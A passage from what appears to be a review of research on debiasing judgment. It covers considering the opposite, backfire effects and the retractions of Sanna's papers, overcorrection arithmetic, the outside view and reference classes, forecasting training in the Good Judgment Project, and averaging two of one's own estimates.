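The alternative had to be believable. In 1993, Hirt and Markman asked 115 baseball followers how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their seven-team division. The average estimate was 46% among people who explained nothing and 69% among those who first explained an Expos win. Also explaining a win by the St. Louis Cardinals brought the estimate back to 45%, and explaining a win by a team of the participant's choice had the same effect. For the Chicago Cubs, the estimate was 51%. But it was still 64% among people who explained a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to do well. If a second explanation lowered the estimate merely by confusing people, the Marlins explanation should have worked as well as the Cardinals one. It may have worked less well partly because people find an unlikely win hard to explain, and such difficulty can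 make counterarguments backfire.

Axt and To still list increased uncertainty as a suggested mechanism by which considering the opposite works, despite this evidence against it. They also list reduced use of mental simulation, whereas Hirt and Markman concluded that people simulate more.

These experiments showed that a second explanation can undo the effect of the first, but they did not show that it makes people accurate. The firefighters' test answers showed no relationship between risk-taking and success, so a student who judged only by them should have chosen 7, the middle of the scale. The students who explained two possibilities returned to about 8.5 because people without any explanation task already believed that risk-taking helps.

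### Supplier ratings with high and low anchors

In the car experiment, the anchor and the estimate were both prices for the same thing. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (Wong, 2024) examined whether an old score on one criterion can distort ratings on others. The 406 participants, who averaged more than six years' experience in evaluating suppliers, read that a supplier had scored either 8 or 2 out of 9 for cost a year earlier. They all then received the same information about its current performance and rated its cost, quality, service and delivery. Before rating the supplier, one group gave two reasons why the old cost score was too high or too low.

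After the high score, giving reasons lowered the average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 (d = 0.33). It also lowered the quality rating (d = 0.31) and the stated likelihood of using the supplier again, from 73.5% to 68.2% (d = 0.31). Service and delivery ratings hardly changed. After the low score, giving reasons had no significant effect on any measure.

The data do not really establish Wong's conclusion that considering the opposite works against high anchors but not low ones. After the low score, the quality, service and delivery ratings all rose, as they should if the instruction was working. The likelihood of using the supplier again also rose, from 60.1% to 65.9%, which is slightly more than it fell after the high score. The significance tests also seem to be one-sided, meaning that they can detect a change only in the predicted direction. In ordinary two-sided tests, none of the three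 reductions after the high score would quite be significant.

The study's best evidence comes from comparing the two anchors. Without any instruction, the old score shifted the likelihood of using the supplier again by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points among people who gave reasons. Wong analysed all the groups together and confirmed that the anchor's effect on this measure depended on the instruction, but found no such dependence for any of the four ratings.

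Another group gave no reasons but, before seeing the old score, imagined the best possible supplier, which would deserve a 9, and the worst possible, which would deserve a 1. In this group, the old score changed the likelihood of using the supplier again by only 4.1 points. Anchoring can apparently shrink without any counterarguments, perhaps because people have a firmer idea of what the numbers mean.

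### Writing counterarguments or reading them

If counterarguments work by bringing neglected evidence to mind, giving people the arguments should also work and save them the effort of generating their own. Siebert and Siebert (2023) compared the two approaches in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after learning that its basis was false.

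Researchers gave 366 people an invented study in which risk-taking firefighters were more successful, and then told them that it was invented. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no relationship between risk-taking and success, the average opinion was 4.26 at the start, 5.55 after the study and 5.10 after the retraction. The main analysis covered the 251 people who still believed in the relationship more than they had at the start.

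These people each received one of four tasks. One group wrote at least three arguments for the opposite relationship, with one example to help them. A second group read three such arguments and thought about them and about possible others. A third read a short explanation of belief perseverance, with a warning to avoid it. A control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

| Task | Shift from original opinion that remained (points) | Improvement over the control group (d) |
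|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questionnaire | 1.19 | – |
| Writing counterarguments | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Reading an explanation of the bias | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Reading counterarguments | −0.12 | 1.36 |

Writing counterarguments removed about a third of the remaining shift, while reading them removed all of it. People who read them ended up very slightly on the other side of their original opinion, but this overshoot was not significant. Siebert and Siebert suggested that some people in the writing group may have been unwilling to make the effort or unable to think of good arguments, but they measured neither.

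The arguments may not have caused even the modest improvement in the writing group. All three treatments, unlike the control, reminded people that the study was invented. The group that read about the bias saw no counterarguments but improved as much as the writing group. The reminder may explain much of the benefit in both groups, but it can't explain why reading counterarguments worked so much better.

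The comparison favours supplied arguments, but it comes from a single experiment on a topic that few participants cared about. Success meant returning to an earlier opinion, and three well-chosen arguments on one side might have moved people just as far from a correct opinion. The arguments people write themselves depend at least partly on what they know, which can protect a correct opinion. The baseball followers, for example, could presumably find little to say for the Marlins, and their estimates barely moved. When arguments are supplied, that protection depends on whoever chose them, which is one reason some researchers have AI systems present arguments for both answers. A fairer comparison of writing and reading would include true beliefs as well as false ones and count how often each method led people to give up a belief they should have kept.

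## When counterarguments increase bias or correct too far

The baseball followers who explained a win by the Florida Marlins hardly changed their estimate for the Expos, perhaps because a Marlins win was so hard to explain. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, proposed that such difficulty can even strengthen a belief, because people who struggle to think of reasons against it may conclude that few exist.

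### The war between the British and the Gurkhas

Sanna and colleagues tested this on hindsight bias, using a scenario adapted from a 1975 study by Fischhoff. The scenario described the campaign that the British in India began in November 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding the frontier of Bengal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave fighters on ground that suited them, and the older British commanders knew only how to fight on plains.

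In the first experiment, 56 undergraduates read this account. A control group wasn't told the outcome and estimated one side's chance of winning. The other students were told that either the British or the Gurkhas had won. They listed two or ten thoughts about how the losing side could have won, then estimated that side's chance of winning. The average estimate was 55% in the control group, 45% after two thoughts and 24% after ten. If the estimates had depended only on the content of the thoughts, listing ten should have produced a higher estimate than listing two.

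Every student who knew the outcome had listed some thoughts, so the experiment could not show whether listing ten thoughts was worse than listing none. A second experiment, with 79 students, added a group that knew the outcome and listed nothing. This time, students who knew the winner estimated how likely they would have thought that result was if nobody had told them.

| Group | Average probability of the outcome | Hindsight bias (points) |
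|---|---|---|
| Outcome unknown | 48.3% | – |
| Outcome known, no thoughts | 58.2% | 9.9 |
| Outcome known, two thoughts | 54.3% | 6.0 |
| Outcome known, ten thoughts | 68.0% | 19.7 |

Ten thoughts doubled the bias, a statistically significant increase. Two thoughts reduced it by 3.9 points, which could easily be chance. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from a 13-point reduction to a 5-point increase. Sanna and colleagues took it as a sign that two thoughts had helped that this group also did not differ significantly from students who didn't know the outcome. With about 20 students in each group, however, the experiment was too small to distinguish a complete remedy from no remedy. Two of the same researchers, Schwarz and Sanna, nevertheless say in a later review with colleagues, *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (2007), that a few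 reasons reduced the bias.

### Difficulty as a sign that few reasons exist

The proposed mechanism is the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people judge by how easily examples come to mind as well as by the examples themselves. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and others, people who recalled 12 times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. Finding 12 is hard, and they presumably concluded that an assertive person would not have to search so long. When the researchers told people that background music might interfere with their memory, the pattern reversed. Similarly, a student who has thought of six ways for the Gurkhas to win and can't find a seventh may decide that a Gurkha victory was never likely. Students who had to list ten thoughts rated the difficulty of the task at a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for students who had to list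 two.

Drawing a conclusion from difficulty is often sensible. An engineer who spends an hour looking for faults in a design and finds none has some evidence that the design is sound. On this account, the students mistakenly overlooked that the researchers had chosen how many ways of winning they had to list. Most students would find it hard to list ten ways to win a colonial war, even if the two sides were evenly matched.

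A simpler explanation is that people run out of good reasons. One student proposed assassinating the British commanders, and including ideas like that may make the whole case look weak. Schwarz and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this explanation. People who read someone else's arguments were more persuaded by long lists than by short ones, but the people who had written the arguments were not. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, Sanna, Schwarz and Small (2002) also varied the feeling of effort while having all participants list five thoughts. Some contracted their brow muscles as they did so, as people do when they concentrate. Those who frowned while considering the alternative rated the known outcome as more likely.

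The 2002 war experiment also found that students who rated the task as harder gave the known outcome a higher probability, with a correlation of 0.78. This is weaker evidence that difficulty affected their estimates than its size suggests, because the correlation was calculated across both groups combined. The ten-thought group gave higher difficulty ratings and higher probabilities, so the two would correlate even if the feeling of difficulty had not affected anyone's estimate.

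### Blaming the difficulty on one's own ignorance

If the difficulty of listing thoughts matters because people treat it as information about the event, giving them another explanation for the difficulty should make them rely on their thoughts again. Sanna and Schwarz (2003) tested this in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, using the American presidential election of 2000. Participants predicted the popular vote the day before the election and tried to recall their predictions on 14 December, the day after Al Gore conceded. Gore's lead in the popular vote was 0.32 points. Some participants first listed 12 thoughts about how Gore could have won. The researchers then told some of this group that perhaps only people with a good knowledge of politics could complete such a hard task, and asked how knowledgeable they were.

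| Task before recalling | Gore's lead as predicted | Gore's lead as recalled | Error in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 0.58 | −3.87 |
| 12 thoughts | 5.26 | 0.61 | −4.65 |
| 12 thoughts, difficulty blamed on own knowledge | 4.71 | 7.52 | +2.81 |

People who listed nothing remembered predicting something close to the real result, which is hindsight bias. Listing twelve thoughts made little difference on its own. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the bias had little room to grow, because people would have had to remember predicting a win for Bush. People who blamed their own knowledge made the opposite error, recalling a bigger lead than they had predicted. Schwarz and colleagues present this as a drawback of removing the bias, but the average error was still smaller than in the group that listed nothing.

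The review also describes a 2004 study of students facing their first psychology exam. Four weeks before the exam, students expected to finish studying 4.4 days ahead of it, whereas students questioned minutes before the exam had finished only 0.3 days ahead. Listing three reasons why they might fail made the early predictions more realistic, but listing 12 did not. Kadous, Krische and Sedor found a similar pattern in 2006 when they gave professional market analysts a company's plans and asked for zero, two or 12 ways the plans might fail. Thinking of two made the analysts' forecasts less optimistic, but thinking of 12 did not. This result deserves particular weight because Sanna had no part in the study. However, it shows only that a long list can fail to help, not that it can make the bias worse.

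### Doubts about the data and the effect

Journals have retracted eight of Sanna's papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*. One concerned feelings of ease in judgments of the past. Another, from 2003, was based on research at the University of North Carolina, where Sanna also worked when the 2002 war experiments appeared. Retraction Watch's *“Invalid data” prompt retraction of another paper from psychologist Sanna* (2012) reproduces the notice, in which Sanna stated that "the data were invalid" and that the co-authors were not responsible. The university formed a committee to investigate but never published its findings.

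The 2002 papers on hindsight are not among those retracted. But in Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack examined nine ease-of-retrieval effects from Sanna's papers and found that all were larger than one standard deviation, far larger than other researchers usually report. In both war experiments, the published averages for two and ten thoughts differ by about 1.1 standard deviations. Schwarz replied that the results fit many other studies and that there was no reason to doubt the pattern would replicate. He also said that Sanna had run the experiments without him present.

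The wider evidence for ease-of-retrieval effects is also in doubt. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the number of examples requested and the judgment, equivalent to a d of about 0.5. Correcting for unpublished failures reduced the correlation to between 0.10 and 0.19. Felt ease accounted for only about half of the effect, even in experiments designed to show it. Schimmack reanalysed these data in Replication Index's *Why are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), giving larger studies more weight, and the corrected effect fell to almost zero. In a new collection of published tests, 83% were significant, but Schimmack estimated that only 8% would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran.

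Large replications support Schimmack. Yeager and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, repeated the assertiveness experiment with 1,325 American adults and found no significant effect. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) failed to replicate it with 661 people and found no effect on eyewitnesses' confidence in three further studies with about 1,000 people in total. In three of their four studies, people found the longer task harder, as intended, but this did not change their judgments.

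Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, found the same in two preregistered experiments with 392 people. They studied how much people like something they had seen paired with pleasant or unpleasant things. Asking people to recall more of those things made recall feel harder but did not change how much they liked it. Yet people who happened to find recall easier showed stronger effects of the pairing. A correlation like the one in the war experiment can therefore appear even when making the task harder has no effect.

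The effect may still be real in some circumstances. Schwarz argues that its size depends on the topic and on what people already know, and Schimmack grants that some of the stronger results come from topics on which participants had little information, such as an obscure war in Nepal. But Schimmack found no credible replication of Sanna's hindsight experiments, so the evidence that a long list of counterarguments makes bias worse is very weak.

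### When a correction is too large

Even if difficulty never makes counterarguments backfire, they can still do harm by moving a judgment too far. Let b be the amount by which a reviewer overrates answers on average, and let c be the amount by which an instruction lowers the ratings. The bias changes from b to b − c. If the scatter of the ratings stays the same, expected squared error falls only when

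(b − c)² < b²

Multiplying out the left side and subtracting b² from both sides gives c² − 2bc < 0, or c(c − 2b) < 0. For a positive b, this is true only when

0 < c < 2b

Suppose a reviewer rates answers 10 points too high, which is a squared bias of 100. Lowering the ratings by 16 points overcorrects, leaving them 6 points too low, but still reduces the squared bias to 36. Lowering them by 25 points leaves them 15 points too low and increases the squared bias to 225.

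In the war experiment, the bias was 9.9 points and ten thoughts moved judgments 9.8 points in the wrong direction, so c was negative and fell below the lower limit. In the election study, people who listed nothing recalled leads that were 3.9 points too small, while people who blamed their own knowledge recalled leads that were 2.8 points too large. This shift of 6.7 points was just inside the upper limit of 7.7.

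An instruction usually goes to a whole group, whose members are not equally biased. Here are four invented reviewers who all lower their ratings by 6 points:

| Bias before | Bias after | Squared bias before | Squared bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 100 | 16 |
| 4 | −2 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | −4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0 | −6 | 0 | 36 |

The average squared bias falls from 30 to 18, but two of the four reviewers get worse. If a study reported only the average, the instruction would look like a success. Any correction makes the reviewer with no bias worse, because when b is zero no value of c satisfies the inequality. A reviewer who was already too harsh would get worse by even more. For the group as a whole, a uniform correction helps if it is smaller than twice the average bias, or 8 points in this example. A correction of 9 points would raise the average squared bias to 39.

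There are signs that people change their judgments even when they have nothing to correct, so the instruction could lead unbiased reviewers into error. When Mussweiler and colleagues' students listed arguments, for example, the size of the shift in their forecasts did not depend reliably on the anchor. The shift seemed to come from the task rather than the bias.

The exam study points the same way, though it is also Sanna's. Students were less confident minutes before the exam than four weeks earlier, and Schwarz and colleagues regard the later view as more realistic. Listing three reasons for success raised their confidence back to the earlier level. Wilson and Brekke's example of people overcorrecting for priming suggests a further risk that people whom the priming never influenced may also correct for it, since they have no obvious way of knowing it didn't affect them. All of this evidence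 is indirect, because none of these studies identified unbiased people and measured whether the instruction made them less accurate. Groups like the professionals in the forensic hindsight study, who showed no significant bias, would suit such a test.

### How many reasons to request

Asking for ten reasons is hard to justify. If the ease-of-retrieval effect is real, the difficulty of finding ten may strengthen the first judgment. Even if it is not, people who must give ten reasons will list trivial or imaginary faults, which may lower a rating that was already right. The studies in which people's own counterarguments helped mostly asked for one to three. Koriat and colleagues asked for one, Wong and Kadous's team for two, and Siebert and Siebert for at least three. No one seems to have compared one, two, three and five reasons on the same judgments, so there is no good evidence for preferring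 any of these numbers to the others.

Listing more reasons can help when people can stop when they choose. Koriat and colleagues found that overconfidence fell more when participants listed every reason they could find than when they wrote a single contradicting one. These results come from different experiments, and the full list included supporting reasons, but they are evidence against a rule that fewer reasons are always better. A reviewer's form could therefore ask for two reasons and leave room for more.

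The form should also let the reviewer write that they looked for a second fault and found none. A correct two-line answer may have no faults, and a reviewer who has to invent one may mark the answer down for it. Reviewers in a hurry could choose this option without searching, so someone would need to recheck a sample of the answers marked this way.

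## Taking an outside view and making a second estimate

People who list reasons against a judgment draw on what they notice about the case, so they can miss considerations it doesn't bring to mind. Taking an outside view means basing the estimate on how other cases turned out. In an example from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, someone who can do a fifth of a project each day expects to finish it in five days. But if they have finished every earlier project just before its deadline, and this one is due in 30 days, the outside view gives an estimate of about 30 days.

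### Why sensible plans run late

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for a US defence agency that a journal published in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out. To predict a new novel's sales, for example, someone could use its plot and author, which are the first kind of information, or the usual sales of novels, which are the second. They argued that people rely mainly on information about the case at hand, even when it is scarce and unreliable.

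The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take despite having seen similar projects overrun. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often make the same error when they are penalized for estimating too low. Part of their explanation is that small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If five things could go wrong, each independently and with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A planner who considers them one at a time and dismisses each as unlikely will expect no delay. Adding a safety margin seldom helps enough, because the new figure stays too close to the original. The durations of past projects, by contrast, include delays that nobody foresaw.

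Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, extended this argument to organisations. They held that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and base their forecasts on plans and scenarios, so their forecasts are too optimistic. Detailed knowledge of a case can make this worse by making the case seem unique, so the person who knows a project best may be the least inclined to look at other projects.

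### How far to move from the average

Predicting the average for every project would waste whatever the planner knows about this one. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step procedure that uses both kinds of information. The forecaster chooses a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and finds the average and the spread of its outcomes. The forecaster then makes an intuitive estimate for the present case, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and corrects the estimate:

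corrected estimate = class mean + r × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

Here r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if predictions are worthless and 1 if they rank and space the outcomes perfectly. Suppose similar projects took 10 weeks on average, the team expects to take 4, and r is 0.4. The corrected estimate is

10 + 0.4 × (4 − 10) = 7.6 weeks

If r were 0, the team should predict 10 weeks, and if r were 1, it could keep its 4.

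The formula follows from how people seem to make intuitive predictions. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 95% of others tends to predict sales in the top 5%, which matches the prediction to the impression. If sales have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the editor rates the manuscript z standard deviations above average, the intuitive estimate is μ + zσ. The best linear prediction is only μ + rzσ, where r is the correlation between the editor's opinions and sales, because a book that makes an outstanding impression usually has less outstanding sales. Replacing zσ with the intuitive estimate minus μ gives the formula.

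This reasoning assumes that the editor hasn't already moderated the estimate. If the editor has, the formula would moderate it a second time. To check, Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking the editor what share of past manuscripts would have made a stronger impression, and what share sold more than the editor now predicts. If the two shares are about equal, the editor has matched the prediction to the impression without moderating it.

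The formula also assumes that intuitive estimates are right on average, which project estimates usually aren't. Suppose teams expect to take 5 weeks on average but take 10. With r at 0.4, the formula raises their average estimate only to 8 weeks, which leaves 40% of the original optimism. A better correction compares the team's estimate with other teams' past estimates instead of with past outcomes. A team that expects 4 weeks, when teams usually expect 5, should predict 10 + 0.4 × (4 − 5) = 9.6 weeks, provided that estimates and outcomes vary by about the same amount. Kahneman and Tversky recommended forecasting the percentage by which a project will exceed its budget instead of its total cost. This has a similar advantage because past overruns reflect past optimism.

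Few people know r, the correlation between their own predictions and the outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking an editor how often they could correctly say which of two novels would sell more copies, then doubling that proportion and subtracting 1. An editor who would be right 80% of the time has an estimated r of 0.6. If this editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies and similar books average 4,000, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. The method is rough, because if impressions and sales both follow bell curves, being right about 80% of pairs implies a correlation of about 0.81, which would raise the estimate to nearly 10,500. But people tend to remember their successes and overstate how predictable past outcomes were, so the editor's true figure may be below 80%.

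An expert may object that the formula almost never predicts an exceptional result. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster who correctly predicts a few exceptional successes must also wrongly predict many others. A publisher that depends on rare best-sellers may still have good reason to back the book, even if it doesn't expect to sell 12,000 copies.

Knowing something about the case reduces uncertainty less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for a single case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the class. When r is 0.4, it is 92% as wide. If 90% of similar projects took between 5 and 15 weeks, the team's 90% range should still be about 9 weeks wide. People usually give much narrower ranges. When they state a range they are 98% sure contains the answer, the answer typically falls outside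 it more than 25% of the time.

Kahneman and Tversky had used these procedures enough to find them workable, but stressed that nobody had evaluated them systematically.

### Which cases count as similar

The editor could compare the new book with others by the same author, with others on the same topic, or with all hardback novels. The widest class gives the most reliable average but includes books that have little in common with this one. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only three, and the new one may sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise here, but they offered no general rule.

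The choice of reference class can change the estimate several-fold. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, consider the American judgment in 2003 that Iraq very probably had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of all countries had or were thought to have nuclear weapons, 13% had some weapon of mass destruction, and 17% of Middle Eastern countries did. Chang and colleagues argue that the gap between these figures and near-certainty should at least have made analysts pause. However, a class of countries that had already used chemical weapons, as Iraq had in the 1980s, would probably have given a much higher figure. Statistics alone can't determine which class is right, because that depends on what makes a country likely to have such weapons.

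Someone who wants a particular answer can look for a reference class that supports it, which lets bias back in. For example, someone reviewing an AI system's answer about a drug for children could start from the error rate in all of the system's audited answers or only in those on children's medicine. Both rates may be out of date if the developer has since updated the system. An organisation can limit bias in the choice of class by fixing the class before anyone sees the case, or by asking for figures from several classes.

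Kahneman's best-known example of the outside view involved a team he belonged to. A colleague, Seymour, compared it with similar teams, and the resulting forecast proved remarkably accurate. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called that accuracy a fluke. He claimed only that a properly chosen group of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside estimate is far off.

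### Evidence from project forecasts

Organisations can apply an outside view without asking anyone to reflect. In *The outside view*, Collins describes a database of outcomes from very large projects, built by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies them. In it, planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. Officials have used the database to adjust cost estimates for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail. An analyst can look up the usual overrun and add it to the planners' figure, even if the planners are convinced their project is different.

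To show that a method is accurate, and not just used, researchers would have to compare adjusted and unadjusted estimates with the final costs of many projects. Even if the adjusted estimates were more accurate, that would not show that telling engineers to think of similar projects improves their estimates, because the engineers would have to remember suitable examples, including embarrassing ones, and accept that those examples were relevant.

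An experiment that Buehler, Griffin and Ross published in 1994 suggests that people find it harder to accept that past experience is relevant than to recall it. Students who only recalled how earlier assignments had gone were still too optimistic about when they would finish a new one, but those who also had to connect that experience to the new assignment were not, on average. The experiment concerned small tasks with deadlines, so it is weak evidence about large projects such as building a railway.

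Chang and colleagues cite several works to support the claim that teaching people to use reference classes works better than pointing out that people neglect these classes. The list makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it includes Kahneman and Tversky's report, which contains no tests, and a paper by Flyvbjerg about forecasting in practice.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

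The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, is another way to make planners less optimistic. Before starting a project, team members imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down why. The premortem still takes an inside view, because the team looks for specific ways this plan could go wrong.

Two findings give the premortem some support. In 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people think of more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as possible. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that a premortem lowered students' confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Neither finding concerns accuracy. Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, as Hirt and Markman found with baseball followers, so a premortem could also lower confidence in a good plan. A premortem is probably better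 for finding faults that the team can fix than for estimating the chance of failure. The record of similar projects is a better starting point for that estimate.

### A short course in forecasting

The largest test of instruction in the outside view comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in the forecasting tournament that Satopää and colleagues later reanalysed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results from the tournament's first two years, and Chang and colleagues report results from all four.

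The researchers recruited volunteers, mostly men and mostly with some postgraduate education, and randomly assigned them to training or no training. They gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update them until each question closed, on average after about three months. The first year's course was the tutorial already described, on similar past cases ("comparison classes" in the researchers' term), averaging and common biases. It also covered past trends and statistical models. It took about 45 minutes, and later versions were meant to take an hour at most.

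| Year | Forecasters, untrained and trained | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 and 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 and 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 and 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 and 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

(These Brier scores add the squared errors for both outcomes, the event happening and not happening, so they are twice the size of the scores given earlier for the same tournament. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.50.)

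The improvement from training was statistically significant every year. Chang and colleagues included only people who had answered more than 30 questions, which could distort the comparison because training may affect how many questions people answer. In the first year, trained forecasters attempted fewer questions. But Mellers and colleagues analysed a much larger share of the participants and also found that training helped.

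The benefit lasted for the eight to ten months of a tournament year, which is a long time for a 45-minute course. However, forecasters could reopen the course whenever they liked, so they did not have to rely on memory. The gains in later years are even weaker evidence of how long the original lesson lasted, because the researchers revised the course each year. Over the four years, several versions of the course worked on four different sets of questions.

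It is hard to say how much of the gain came from comparison classes. In the final year, trained forecasters ticked a box to show which principle they had used for each forecast they explained. Forecasts based on comparison classes had an average error score of 0.17, compared with 0.49 for the forecasts that untrained people explained. But people chose when to use the principle, and they may have used it mainly on questions with an obvious and informative base rate. The scores therefore partly reflect the situations in which people used each principle. Post-mortem analysis had the worst score, 1.04, presumably because people do one after a forecast has gone badly.

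The first year allowed a better comparison, because some forecasters took a course on scenarios instead, which taught them to question assumptions, imagine best and worst cases, and make their probabilities add up. Among people working alone, the scenario course improved scores by 11%, about as much as the comparison-class course. When Mellers and colleagues also included people who worked in teams or saw other people's forecasts, the comparison-class course did significantly better, but both courses beat no training. Much of the benefit may therefore come from any sensible instruction in careful forecasting.

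Extra effort does not seem to explain the benefit of training. In the final year, trained forecasters spent 3.7 hours a week on the task and untrained forecasters spent 4.1, which was not a significant difference. Trained forecasters updated each forecast slightly more often in the first year, but training still helped after Mellers and colleagues controlled for this.

An outside view can also look wrong in a particular case. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation, with at least one civilian death, in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such a period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained individuals 1.31. These are the scores for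 constant forecasts of 15% and 19%, so the two groups' forecasts differed little, and one surprising event cannot show which group judged the risk better.

### Estimating twice and averaging

When no record of similar cases exists, people can still make a second estimate themselves. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed a method they called dialectical bootstrapping. People assume that their first estimate is wrong, think of a few reasons why, and consider whether those reasons mean it is too high or too low. They then make a new estimate and average the two.

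The average is not always better than the first estimate. Let e be the error of the first estimate, taken as positive, and d the error of the second, which is negative if the second falls on the other side of the truth. The average has an error of (e + d)/2, so it beats the first estimate only when

−e < (e + d)/2 < e

Doubling each part and subtracting e gives

−3e < d < e

Suppose an answer deserves a rating of 60 and a reviewer first gives it 70. Averaging helps if the second rating is between 30 and 70:

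| Second rating | Average | Error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 72.5 | 12.5 |
| 65 | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 55 | 5 |
| 30 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 45 | 15 |

Averaging the two ratings protects against overcorrection. If the correct rating is 60, a reviewer who replaced the 70 with a 40 would be 20 points too low, but the average would be only 5 points too low. However, averaging also gives a better second rating only half the weight. If the second rating is exactly 60, the average is still 5 points too high.

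Averaging two estimates that differ only by chance reduces noise but leaves any bias they share. Considering the opposite is supposed to help by bringing different knowledge to mind, so that the second estimate has a different bias.

### Does the instruction add anything to a second guess?

Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then followed the dialectical instruction to make a second estimate, and the others estimated again without it. For each question, the researchers calculated how much averaging a student's two estimates reduced the error of the first, and took each student's median across the 40 questions. The average reduction was 4.1% with the instruction and 0.3% without it. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced the error by 7.1%. With the instruction, 36 of the 50 students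 improved and 12 got worse.

White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found that the instruction's advantage depended on this use of medians. Students who estimated again without the instruction repeated their first answer 20% of the time, while those with the instruction almost never did. If a student improves on 16 questions, gets worse on 14 and repeats the same answer on 10, the median gain is zero, however large the improvements are. More than half of the students without the instruction had a median gain of exactly zero. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, that error fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

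Herzog and Hertwig (2013) agreed in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, that the advantage depends on how accuracy is measured. They argued that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real obstacle, and that a measure may properly count the benefit of overcoming it. Their defence would be stronger if overcoming that reluctance had also made the dates more accurate by the other measure.

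One step of the instruction, asking whether the first guess was too high or too low, may do harm. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine preregistered studies with 8,465 people. All participants had to give a second guess that differed from their first, and some had to answer this question before doing so. In the first five studies, which mostly concerned other people's habits and preferences, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess in 47% to 55% of cases without the question and in 46% to 50% with it. The share was lower with the question in all five studies, significantly so in three.

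Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people who are asked only to guess again tend to drift back towards their usual opinion, so an extreme first guess leads to a more moderate second one. People who must choose a direction start from their first guess and more often make a more extreme second one. About three-quarters of first guesses in these studies were already too extreme, so moving further in that direction usually made them worse. Having to choose a direction helped when the true answer was extreme, but someone who doesn't know the answer cannot easily tell whether it is.

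Later researchers asked people to make the second estimate as someone they often disagree with would. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates*, reported that this improved the average of the two estimates in five preregistered experiments with 6,425 people. Taking the perspective of someone they agreed with did no better than guessing again, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*. But Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, argued that the analysis had not allowed for the instruction's effect varying between questions. Testing thousands of people on one set of questions does not show whether the effect would hold for others.

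Three further preregistered experiments, with 2,884 people, largely explain the disagreement. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025) found that the method helped on hard questions but hurt on easier ones. The inequality above suggests that this is because the range of helpful second estimates is four times as wide as the first error. Someone who is 20 points off has an 80-point range to hit, while someone who is 2 points off has an 8-point range, which a deliberately different estimate will often miss. A reviewer should therefore use the method only when quite unsure of a rating.

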